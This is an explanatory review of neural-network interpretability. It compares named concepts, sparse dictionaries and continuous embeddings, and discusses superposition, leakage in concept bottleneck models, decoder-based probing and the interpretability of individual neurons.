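# Describing what neural networks represent: discrete concepts, sparse dictionaries and continuous embeddings

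## What a feature is, and three ways to describe one

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, such as naming the object in a photograph, by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers. It works in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before, does simple arithmetic on it and passes on a new list. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in those lists stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out after training, but they still disagree about what form the answer should take.

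When InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, processes a photograph of a cup with a curved rim, an early layer produces a list of a few hundred numbers, called its *activation*, for each patch of the photograph. Each number is the output of one *neuron*, a built-in unit that computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces any negative result with zero (a step called ReLU). In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in this layer whose output is high when the patch contains a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels, and low for straight lines and sharp corners. Each of these neurons has its highest output for curves at a particular tilt, so rotating the photograph changes which of them respond most strongly to the rim.

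A *direction* is a weighted combination of neurons, say 0.8 of one curve neuron and 0.6 of its neighbour. Multiplying each neuron's output by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, which is how far an activation extends along the direction. A neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. Whether neurons are special among directions depends on the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that an engineer could change the axes of some layers at random and undo the change in the next layer's weights. The network would compute the same outputs with entirely different neurons. A ReLU rules this out because it acts on neurons one at a time, which gives features in that layer some reason to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

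Researchers call the whole activation an *embedding* when they treat it as a point in a space where similar inputs are close together. The point for the cup's rim tilted by 20 degrees should be close to the point for the same rim tilted by 25 degrees and far from the point for a patch of fur.

People often use *concept* and *feature* interchangeably. A *concept* is a property that people can name. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) gives wearing a hat, being a taxi and being yellow as examples. *Feature* is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered "any function of the input", but this is too broad, since "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". They also considered "a property humans understand", but this excludes any unnamed chemical structure that a protein-folding model might have found. They settled, loosely, on a property to which a large enough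 network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Four years later, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) still uses the word for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. In practice, a feature is whatever unit a researcher takes the network to represent, whether a neuron, a direction or a region of activation space. It may match one concept, several or none.

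### One activation, three descriptions

The simplest way to describe the cup's rim is with a checklist. A researcher lists concepts in advance, such as curve, stripes, fur and red, and marks which ones the activation contains. Anyone can read the result, but it can only include concepts that the researcher thought to list.

A sparse dictionary replaces the list with thousands of directions, called *atoms*, that an algorithm learns from the activations themselves. The algorithm has to find atoms such that a handful are enough to rebuild any one activation. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained for this job. The rim might be described as atom 4,112 at strength 0.9 and atom 17,350 at strength 0.4, with every other atom at zero (the figures are invented). The atoms have no names, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

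One can also treat the whole activation as a point and describe it by the points near it, without listing separate features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, using sentences that varied mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature, an age or a colour. The activations fell along smooth curved shapes, called manifolds, on which nearby points had similar meanings.

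These descriptions are compatible. All of them start from the same list of numbers, and, as Bhalla and colleagues note, a dictionary good enough to rebuild that list must also preserve its geometry. They differ in how easily a person can extract a given piece of information.

### Presence and position

The usual contrast, "discrete or continuous", combines two questions. The first is whether the patch contains a curve, which has a yes-or-no answer. The second is how the curve is tilted, and the answer is a position within a range, here 20 degrees. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into a formal model. They suppose that an activation is a sum of a few active factors out of a great many, and that each active factor contributes one point from its own range of possibilities. Describing the activation then means selecting the factors and locating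 the point within each. They argue that sparsity should apply only to the selection, because few factors should be active but there is no reason to favor some tilts of a curve over others. They offer this as a hypothesis about networks, not an established fact.

A checklist records which features are present. It can record a feature's position, such as a curve's tilt, only in steps, by splitting "curve" into "curve tilted 0 to 15 degrees" and so on. A point in a continuous space captures both presence and position but mixes them together, since two activations can lie far apart because of tilt, colour or the presence of a second object.

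People call sparse dictionaries discrete, but they are discrete only in which atoms are active. Each atom's strength is a continuous number that normally measures how much of something there is. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), for instance, it is the extent to which a text discusses cats. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) likewise treat a longer vector in the same direction as the same feature at greater intensity. Suppose an atom responds best to curves tilted by 20 degrees, and its strength is 0.5. The curve could be a faint one at 20 degrees or a bold one at 35. A second atom with a neighbouring preferred tilt would distinguish these cases, because the ratio of the two strengths depends on the tilt and their overall size depends on the boldness. The dictionary therefore does represent the tilt, but across several atoms, so a label on any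 single atom will miss it.

How much this matters should depend on the data. De Senneville and colleagues note that no two photographs of bananas have exactly the same yellow, while the word "yellow" is always the same entry in a language model's finite vocabulary, so they expect richer structure in image networks. But the temperatures and colours in Llama suggest that language models also form continuous ranges after the input layer.

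### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind the sparse dictionary, and behind much of the work with named concepts, stands an assumption called the *linear representation hypothesis*. It holds that an activation is a sum of directions, each standing for one concept:

x = Σ zᵢdᵢ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here x is the activation, dᵢ is the direction for concept i, and zᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. For most concepts, zᵢ is zero on most inputs. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of the word "Paris", which might be a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with no "baseball".

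The equation alone is trivial, because any list of numbers is a sum of directions if each neuron counts as a direction. The hypothesis has content because it also requires that only a few of the zᵢ are nonzero for any one input and that the number of concepts, M, far exceeds the number of neurons. Peng and colleagues prove that conditions of this kind nearly determine the decomposition. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most K atoms, and the inputs are varied enough to exercise every combination of K. Then any smaller dictionary that rebuilds the activations exactly must use at least 2K atoms for some input. They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The new word replaces two words for that scene, but describing a tree on its own then takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". This is about the best formal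 reason for counting "cat" and "car" as features and "cat plus car" as a mixture, but the proof only shows what follows if networks are built this way.

Elhage and colleagues argue that networks would represent features as directions because every neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum. A weighted sum can pick out a direction in a single step, while information in a more convoluted form would take extra layers to extract. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear, and a feature such as "curve" is itself a highly nonlinear function of the pixels.

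"Linear" also means different things to different researchers. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the claim, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which lie around a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. The Anthropic note instead separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they add together and scale, and it treats the second as the one that matters. A circle of weekdays violates the first claim but can still satisfy the second. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) warns that, in image networks, a linear classifier may separate the values of a concept perfectly even though no consistent direction leads from one value to another.

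The choice of feature can also decide the result. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Nanda and others on a small language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers using only the model's activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the categories were "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The model's representation of the board was equally linear in both cases, and the first classifiers did worse because they used the wrong labels.

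### Superposition

If a layer had at least as many neurons as concepts, each concept could have a direction at right angles to all the others, and reading one would never disturb another. But networks seem to need far more concepts than a layer has neurons. De Senneville and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model for images and text, whose activations have 2,560 entries and whose output vocabulary has 151,936 items, each with its own direction. That is about 60 directions per dimension, so they have to overlap. *Superposition* means storing more features than a layer has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly.

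For example, a two-dimensional plane can represent three features as arrows of length 1, drawn from the same point and spaced 120 degrees apart. We read a feature by measuring how far the activation extends along its arrow. Each arrow extends 1 along itself and −0.5 along each of the other two.

| Strengths stored | Readouts | After a cutoff at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
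| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the interference is all negative, so a cutoff at zero (a ReLU) recovers the original exactly. With two active at full strength, both come out halved. If the second feature is only half as strong as the first, it vanishes. Some of this error comes from how the features are read rather than how they are stored. Each point in the plane can be written in only one way as a sum of at most two of the arrows with non-negative strengths, so a better procedure than one multiplication and a cutoff could recover both features. In the last row, the three arrows cancel, and no procedure can recover the features because the activation is the same as if none were present.

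Elhage and colleagues work out when the bargain pays. For a network with no ReLU and equally important features, the cost of a set of directions is

Σᵢ (1 − ‖dᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of a direction and dᵢ·dⱼ is the overlap between two of them. The first sum is the price of leaving features out and the second is the price of interference. Three full-length arrows at 120 degrees cost 1.5, since there are six ordered pairs at 0.25 each. Keeping two features at right angles and dropping the third costs 1. Shortening the three arrows brings their cost down to 1 at best, so a linear network gains nothing from the extra feature. A ReLU changes the sum. When one feature is active at a time, negative overlaps become free, and the triangle costs nothing at all.

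"Toy Models of Superposition" reports the same trade-off in small networks trained to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap positively, so activating one feature partly activates its neighbours, and the network has to filter out this interference. Large networks have more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

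The toy networks prove that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) say there is now ample evidence that it does. However, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that ordinary neurons in language models give as sparse a set of features as an SAE does.

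### Where the ideas came from

Sparse dictionaries predate their use on neural networks. In 1996 the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained an algorithm using only natural images and a sparsity requirement, and it learned small oriented edge detectors like those in the brain's primary visual cortex. The idea of meaningful directions owes much to word embeddings. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Lee and colleagues caution that such arithmetic was always inconsistent. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and under 30 per cent in a larger one. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and called such neurons *polysemantic*. They also found a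 pure car detector whose signal the next layer spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. They named this superposition, and work on the 2022 toy networks provided a theory for it. By Lee and colleagues' count, five papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

Describing a particular network has a natural order. The first step is to choose the units of description, which can be named concepts from a list, the network's own neurons, or the entries of a dictionary that has to be fitted first. The next is to determine whether the resulting features are discrete or vary continuously and, if they vary, how to fit features that have internal coordinates. It is then possible to measure how much perceptual detail the description keeps, down to the tilt of a curve. Naming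 comes late because a name is a guess that needs its own test, and even a well-named feature may be an artefact of the fitting or something the network never uses. There is little basis for preferring one description to another until these checks are done.

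## Starting from a list of named concepts

To describe an activation with a checklist, researchers need a set of concepts and a way to tell which of them the activation contains. People supply both by labelling examples. Researchers can then compare the labels with existing neurons, fit a new direction to each label, or train a network that has to predict the labels before it predicts anything else.

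### Matching neurons to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared neurons with labels directly. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept occupies. The networks they studied were convolutional, meaning that each neuron applies the same weights at every location in an image and so produces a map of outputs. The procedure for one neuron has four steps:

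1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's map.
2. Find the output that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all locations.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region above that cutoff.
4. For each concept, divide the area that the marked and labelled regions share by the area that they cover together, summing both areas over the images.

The neuron's highest-scoring concept becomes its label if the score exceeds 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share only 8 pixels (8/192 is 0.042). Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change how many neurons get a label but not how networks rank.

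The second step makes a graded output binary and also limits which concepts can match. A neuron's marked region covers about 0.5 per cent of the total image area. If a colour fills a fifth of the total image area, the neuron's score for it can't exceed roughly 0.005/0.2, or 0.025, even if the neuron responds only to that colour.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated individual neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They used only neurons that people had already managed to describe. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71 per cent of these neurons in the last convolutional layer but only 37 per cent in the first, where Broden had too few suitable colours and textures. They accepted descriptions written by people for 91 per cent in the last layer and 82 per cent in the first. Some misses are understandable. For example,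 *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) shows a neuron that raters called a window detector and the algorithm matched to "chequered".

Bau and colleagues used the same method to test whether neurons match concepts better than other directions do. They took the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and rotated the axes at random. The rotation loses no information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80 per cent. In this layer, at least, concepts on the list line up with neurons far more often than with arbitrary directions.

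### Fitting a direction to a concept

When no single neuron matches "striped", a combination of neurons might. To find one, a researcher collects activations for photographs with and without stripes and fits a *linear probe*. This is a classifier that consists of a direction and a cutoff for how far an activation must extend along that direction to count as striped.

In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues named such a direction a *concept activation vector* and added a test of whether the network's output depends on it. For a photograph of a zebra, they calculate how much the network's "zebra" score would change if each neuron's output rose slightly. Suppose the score rises by 2 per unit of one neuron and falls by 1 per unit of another, and the stripe direction is 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the second. The score's sensitivity to the stripe direction is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, so a small step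 in that direction raises the score. They repeat this for many zebra photographs and report the share with a positive sensitivity. As a control, they do the same with directions fitted to random sets of photographs.

The result depends heavily on the examples. If every striped photograph also shows grass, the direction will partly represent grass. The score counts only the sign of each effect, not its size, so a tiny positive effect on every zebra image gives 100 per cent. De Senneville and colleagues add that every concept needs its own labelled data, and that a colour probe fitted on blue gives no information about yellow. The sensitivity step matters because a probe alone can find information that the network never uses.

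### Forcing predictions through the names

A *concept bottleneck model*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds the list of concepts into the network. The standard test uses photographs of 200 bird species, labeled with 112 yes-or-no attributes. One part of the network predicts the attributes from the photograph. A second part, often a weighted sum, predicts the species from the attributes alone. An expert can correct a wrong attribute and see how the prediction changes. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak, where changing the size from "medium" to "large" might change the prediction from crow to raven.

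Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true attributes. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's finished predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the final label)

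where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ at zero, this is an ordinary network and the names mean nothing.

The designer also has to choose what passes between the parts. A *hard* bottleneck passes 0 or 1 for each concept, and a *soft* one passes a graded value such as 0.8. Graded values can keep information that binary values lose. In *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Akata, Reed and colleagues (2014) give the example of rating a rat, a monkey and a whale on the attribute "big". Binary values of 0, 0 and 1 make the rat and the monkey equal, while graded values of 2, 10 and 90 preserve the order and some information about the distances. When they used attributes to recognise species with no training photographs, using graded values instead of binary ones raised accuracy from 52.0 to 66.7 per cent on animals and from 37.8 to 50.1 per cent on birds.

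In a bottleneck, however, a soft value is usually the first part's confidence that the concept is present, not a measure of how much of it there is. That confidence can depend on anything in the image.

### Leakage

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a model on a task for which its concepts should have been useless. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contained no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both concepts was always no, so the second part of the model should have done no better than chance, but it reached 69 per cent accuracy.

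*Leakage* occurs when a concept's value contains information that its name doesn't cover. Suppose the output for "is a 4" is 0.004 for most odd digits and 0.001 for most even ones (invented figures). Both round to zero, but the second part of the model, which predicts odd or even, can separate them with a cutoff at 0.002. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, this output had a correlation of −0.72 with the main axis along which the images varied, and that axis alone predicts odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. They had trained the first part, which outputs the concepts, without any reference to the task, so its training didn't reward it for encoding extra information about odd and even.

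Joint training encourages the concept outputs to carry extra information that helps predict the label. In a second experiment, the label was yes if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the list of concepts covered only two of the three. The true yes-or-no values of those two determine the label when they agree, but leave yes and no equally likely when they differ. Using only these values, a random "yes" case and a random "no" case are indistinguishable a quarter of the time, so the AUC, the chance of ranking the "yes" case higher, is at most 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. The soft bottleneck reached 0.999, and each of its two named outputs also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

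*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team within the concept "young". An expert who corrects "young" in such a model would also erase the team name. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to training a network to predict a concept, which rewards a representation for being sufficient (containing everything about the concept) but not for being minimal (containing nothing else).

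The obvious remedy is to round each concept's value to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data whose concepts revealed nothing about the label. Soft values still gave high accuracy, while hard (rounded) values gave about 50 per cent, as uninformative concepts should. But Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even the hard values of many meaningless concepts, each defined by a random cut through the data, can reveal a good deal about an image. Each yes-or-no answer adds a little information, and enough of them can identify an image quite precisely. Rounding therefore helps keep hidden information out of each concept's value, but it doesn't guarantee that the concepts' names explain the prediction.

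### Measuring leakage

Accuracy on the concepts is no guide to leakage, because a model can round to the right answer every time and still hide information in the decimals. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the soft values give about the label once the hard values are known. Parisini and colleagues compare the predicted concept ĉ with the true one c:

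leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, and I is the amount by which knowing a concept reduces it. In the digit example, the true concept values are always zero, so I(c; y) is 0 and any information about y in the predictions counts as leakage. A companion score measures how much more information two predicted concepts share than their true values do.

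Parisini and colleagues trained two soft bottlenecks on rendered 3D shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and one at 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, the model with λ at 0.1 still predicted every label correctly, but the other model's accuracy fell to about 33 per cent. Its label predictor had learned to rely on hidden structure in the predicted concepts, which is absent from the zeros and ones of the true concepts. Across eight datasets, the leakage score correlated with this kind of drop in accuracy at between 0.49 and 0.84.

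In the same experiments, leakage rose when training gave little weight to the concepts. It also rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when Parisini and colleagues removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the second part was too simple for the task. In the latter case, the first part did some of the second part's computation in advance. This is awkward because people choose a simple second part to make the model easier to understand.

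The scores are estimates, so they warrant some caution. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that their measure depends on the classifier used to estimate it. They validated it mainly on synthetic data, where the right answer is known.

### Giving each concept a vector

Hard values cost accuracy whenever the list is incomplete. The reply of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues was to give each concept more room. For every image and concept, their *concept embedding model* produces two vectors, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p. It passes on the mixture

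v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

An expert who knows that the concept is present sets p to 1, which selects v⁺. During training, the model receives such corrections at random, so it learns to respond to them. With only six concepts, the model was about 5 percentage points more accurate on photographs of celebrities than a network trained without concepts.

The vectors contain much more than the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained one model on 28 of the 112 bird attributes, and a simple classifier then recovered the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3 per cent accuracy. They count this as evidence of meaningful representations, but it is leakage by the standard of the digit experiment. Parisini and colleagues point out that removing up to 90 per cent of the bird attributes from training barely reduces these models' accuracy, which suggests that the named concepts contribute little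 to that accuracy. They also found that stronger training on the concepts increased the information each vector contained about the others.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary. If the list lacks "scales", a model that uses the listed concepts only for their stated meanings can't identify reptiles reliably, so it must get the missing information some other way. He calls leakage *benign* if it supplies what the list lacks while each concept's own information stays in a part that an expert can correct. To encourage benign leakage, he penalises the model for predicting wrong labels when it is given the true concepts. With 22 bird attributes, a model that also had 500 unlabelled numbers reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, against 47.6 per cent for a bottleneck with minimal leakage, and it predicted the attributes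 about equally well. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin corrections. It is weaker as a defence of the explanation, because most of the extra 26 points must come from information that the 22 names don't cover. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with the same list would explain no more and be less accurate. That seems right if the goal is a good bird classifier, but for someone who wants to know what the network represents, the main question is now what the 500 unnamed numbers encode.

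A low leakage score also doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant. An energy-based variant scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so it can do so without encoding extra information in them.

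### Pairing discrete and continuous codes

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) keeps both discrete and continuous values but doesn't need an initial list of concepts. An encoder first learns from unlabelled images to give each object a set of continuous vectors, with different vectors for properties such as colour and shape. A clustering algorithm then groups similar vectors and stores typical members of each group. For each property, a new object receives the code of the nearest stored example, so its description might be "B4, C7, H1". People look at examples to find out what a code means, and they can merge two codes for the same colour or delete a bad one.

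This compresses 2,048 numbers per object to at most 16 codes. In tests on rendered scenes of simple shapes, a classifier trained on 2,000 examples identified properties with 97.3 per cent accuracy from the codes and 98.9 per cent from the continuous vectors. With only 20 examples, the codes did better, at 88.6 per cent against 79.1 per cent. These scenes suit the method because their objects come in a few fixed colours, shapes, sizes and materials, so discrete codes lose little information. Even there, some codes had no simple name, such as one that covered certain blues along with green and purple.

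### Using the network's own decoder as a probe

The Decoder-as-a-Probe method of de Senneville and colleagues uses a vision-language model's own decoder instead of a new classifier. The model's encoder turns an image into one vector per patch, and its language decoder takes these vectors and a question as input. The decoder can already answer "Which word best describes the color of this object?", so it extracts the colour somewhere in its computation. The method approximates that computation with a single linear step.

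Let v be the average of the patch vectors that an object covers, and h the activation from which the decoder picks its next word. With the question fixed, the researchers calculate how h changes in response to small changes in v, and average the result over a few images. This gives a matrix J and the approximation

h ≈ b + J(v − v₀)

where b and v₀ are the average values of h and v. Every word t in the vocabulary has its own direction wₜ, and its score is wₜ · J(v − v₀). "Yellow" thus gets a direction among the image vectors even if none of the images was yellow. A concept activation vector starts from labelled examples and then checks the output's sensitivity, while here the sensitivity itself defines the direction.

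The score leaves out the average b because b favours common words and the answers that came up during fitting. It makes "blue" about 33 times as likely as "red". Without b, "taxi" can score highest when the question is about colour. De Senneville and colleagues therefore use b only to select which words can be answers, allowing 200 for attributes and 5,000 for object names.

They tested the method on Qwen3-VL-4B, using 16 images for each of four "seen" concepts per question. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For seen concepts the choice is among those four, and for unseen concepts it is among 27 colours, 10 materials, 17 shapes, 21 activities or 1,313 object names.

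| Question | Decoder-as-a-Probe, seen | Trained probe, seen | Full model, seen | Decoder-as-a-Probe, unseen | Full model, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 72.5 | 55.0 | 90.0 | 51.2 | 72.1 |
| Material | 78.9 | 63.6 | 89.5 | 65.8 | 77.4 |
| Shape | 65.5 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 53.9 | 63.4 |
| Activity | 84.9 | 80.3 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 64.6 |
| Object name | 78.7 | 86.8 | 82.3 | 24.3 | 28.5 |

The trained probe has no entry for unseen concepts because it can't name them. It does better on object names, and de Senneville and colleagues suggest this is because an object's identity dominates its vector, so a probe finds it easily from a few labels. They add that they aim to match the model's answers, right or wrong. This aim doesn't fully explain the gap, because the trained probe also agreed with the model's own choice of name more often, 81.5 per cent of the time against 75.0.

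The advantage is clearer in *steering*, which means deliberately changing an activation to see how the output changes. Pushing an object's vectors along the decoder's direction for a seen colour made the model report that colour in 83.5 per cent of cases. Directions from a trained probe succeeded in 26.0 per cent of cases with the same number of images and 57.0 per cent with 16 times as many. For unseen colours, the decoder's directions succeeded in 25.2 per cent of cases. The decoder's directions also had fewer side effects. When both methods were set to succeed equally often on yes-or-no attributes, the decoder's directions changed the object's name in 4.7 per cent of cases, compared with 16.8 per cent for the probe's.

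The method beat trained probes on colour, material and shape in all four other models tested. But on one of them, Ministral 3 8B, it recognised seen activities only 46.0 per cent of the time, against 69.5 per cent for the probe. The method's linear approximation also predicted Qwen's exact answer only about a third of the time when Qwen could answer an attribute question with any word.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

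Reading through the decoder replaces a short list of concepts with every word the model can produce, but it still needs a word for the concept and a question to ask. The vocabulary contains only the fragment "mar", not "maroon", and steering towards maroon never worked. "Orange" is both a colour and a fruit, so the method named 20 per cent of orange-coloured objects "orange", while the model itself did so for 4 per cent. When the researchers asked "What state is this in?" to find out whether something was wet or broken, the answers included the US state Hawaii.

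Shades are a harder test than the base colours scored above, where de Senneville and colleagues counted "light yellow" as yellow. When they asked separately whether objects were pale blue, the model was right 93.5 per cent of the time, while their method and the trained probe were both right 65.2 per cent of the time. They suspect that averaging over patches dilutes details that occupy little of the object, such as hair colour. This explanation is less convincing for pale blue, which often covers the whole object. The model evidently has the information, but no single direction they tried recovers it well.

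Directions for named concepts can still represent values between those names. When de Senneville and colleagues generated a sequence of images that changed gradually from yellow through orange to red, the vectors moved gradually between the corresponding directions. A researcher who knows which two colours to look for can therefore place a shade between them without having a word for it, so the vocabulary limits what researchers look for more than how finely they can measure it.

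The more serious gap in such a list is the properties that nobody thought to include. Broden has no labels for curves at particular tilts, so the curve neurons in InceptionV1 would probably score badly on it, despite being among the best understood in any network. A low score from Network Dissection can mean either that a neuron has no clear meaning or that its meaning isn't on the list. To tell which, a researcher has to look at what the neuron responds to and then find a name for it.

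## Reading the network's own neurons

Neurons are the easiest units to study because they are already part of the network. A linear probe needs labelled examples and a sparse dictionary needs training, but anyone who can run a network can record its neurons' outputs. The basic method is to run a large collection of images or texts through the network and look at the ones that produce a neuron's highest outputs. Many researchers gave up on this approach for language models around 2023, and several groups returned to it in 2026.

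Neurons in language models are a little more complicated than those in InceptionV1. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. The neurons are in a part of each layer called the MLP. In the Llama and Qwen models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a value u, and its output is

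a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative, so the gate controls whether the neuron responds much. If g is 3, the output a is 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3 and u is 2, the output is only −0.3. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a list of weights that stays the same for every input.

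Because the output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, one neuron can respond to a different thing with each sign. Researchers call each sign a *pole* and usually interpret the two separately. A neuron with large positive outputs for chess and large negative outputs for soup would therefore count as having two clean poles, not as polysemantic.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early evidence from image networks was encouraging. In AlexNet, neurons matched labelled concepts far more often than random directions did. But InceptionV1 had the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and neurons in language models looked much harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls two results from 2023. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning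 the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used a language model to explain another model's neurons, and found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives two more reasons. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, so no single neuron would explain why a model can recall a given fact.

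A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network has more features than neurons. Superposition seemed to explain all such neurons, and the remedy was to fit a dictionary that separates the overlapping features, but superposition is only one possible cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three others, the simplest being features that don't line up with neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron responds to both features, even though their directions are at right angles and the layer has no more features than neurons.

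### Recursive generalization

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons. He blames the model's architecture, which he says made the later layers learn badly. He retrained the model with changes that engineers adopted after InceptionV1 to help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. He judges 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new last layer to be easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the original.

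Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of space caused polysemanticity, the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated things the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has separate neurons for particular cars. This is the strongest evidence in the essay because the comparison changes little besides size. However, it rests on his own judgement of what is interpretable, and it concerns an image classifier, whose last layer we would expect to contain nameable objects.

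Cammarata also rejects the original example of superposition, the car signal spread over dog neurons in *Zoom In*. He argues that the dog neurons weren't storing the car, because no later neuron reads that combination to recover it. He knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

His alternative is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones, which can lead to others in turn. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would think it detected two unrelated patterns. In recursive generalization, patterns share a neuron because one developed from the other, whereas in superposition they can share it just because they rarely interfere with each other. Researchers can look for the intermediate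 steps in copies of the network saved earlier in training.

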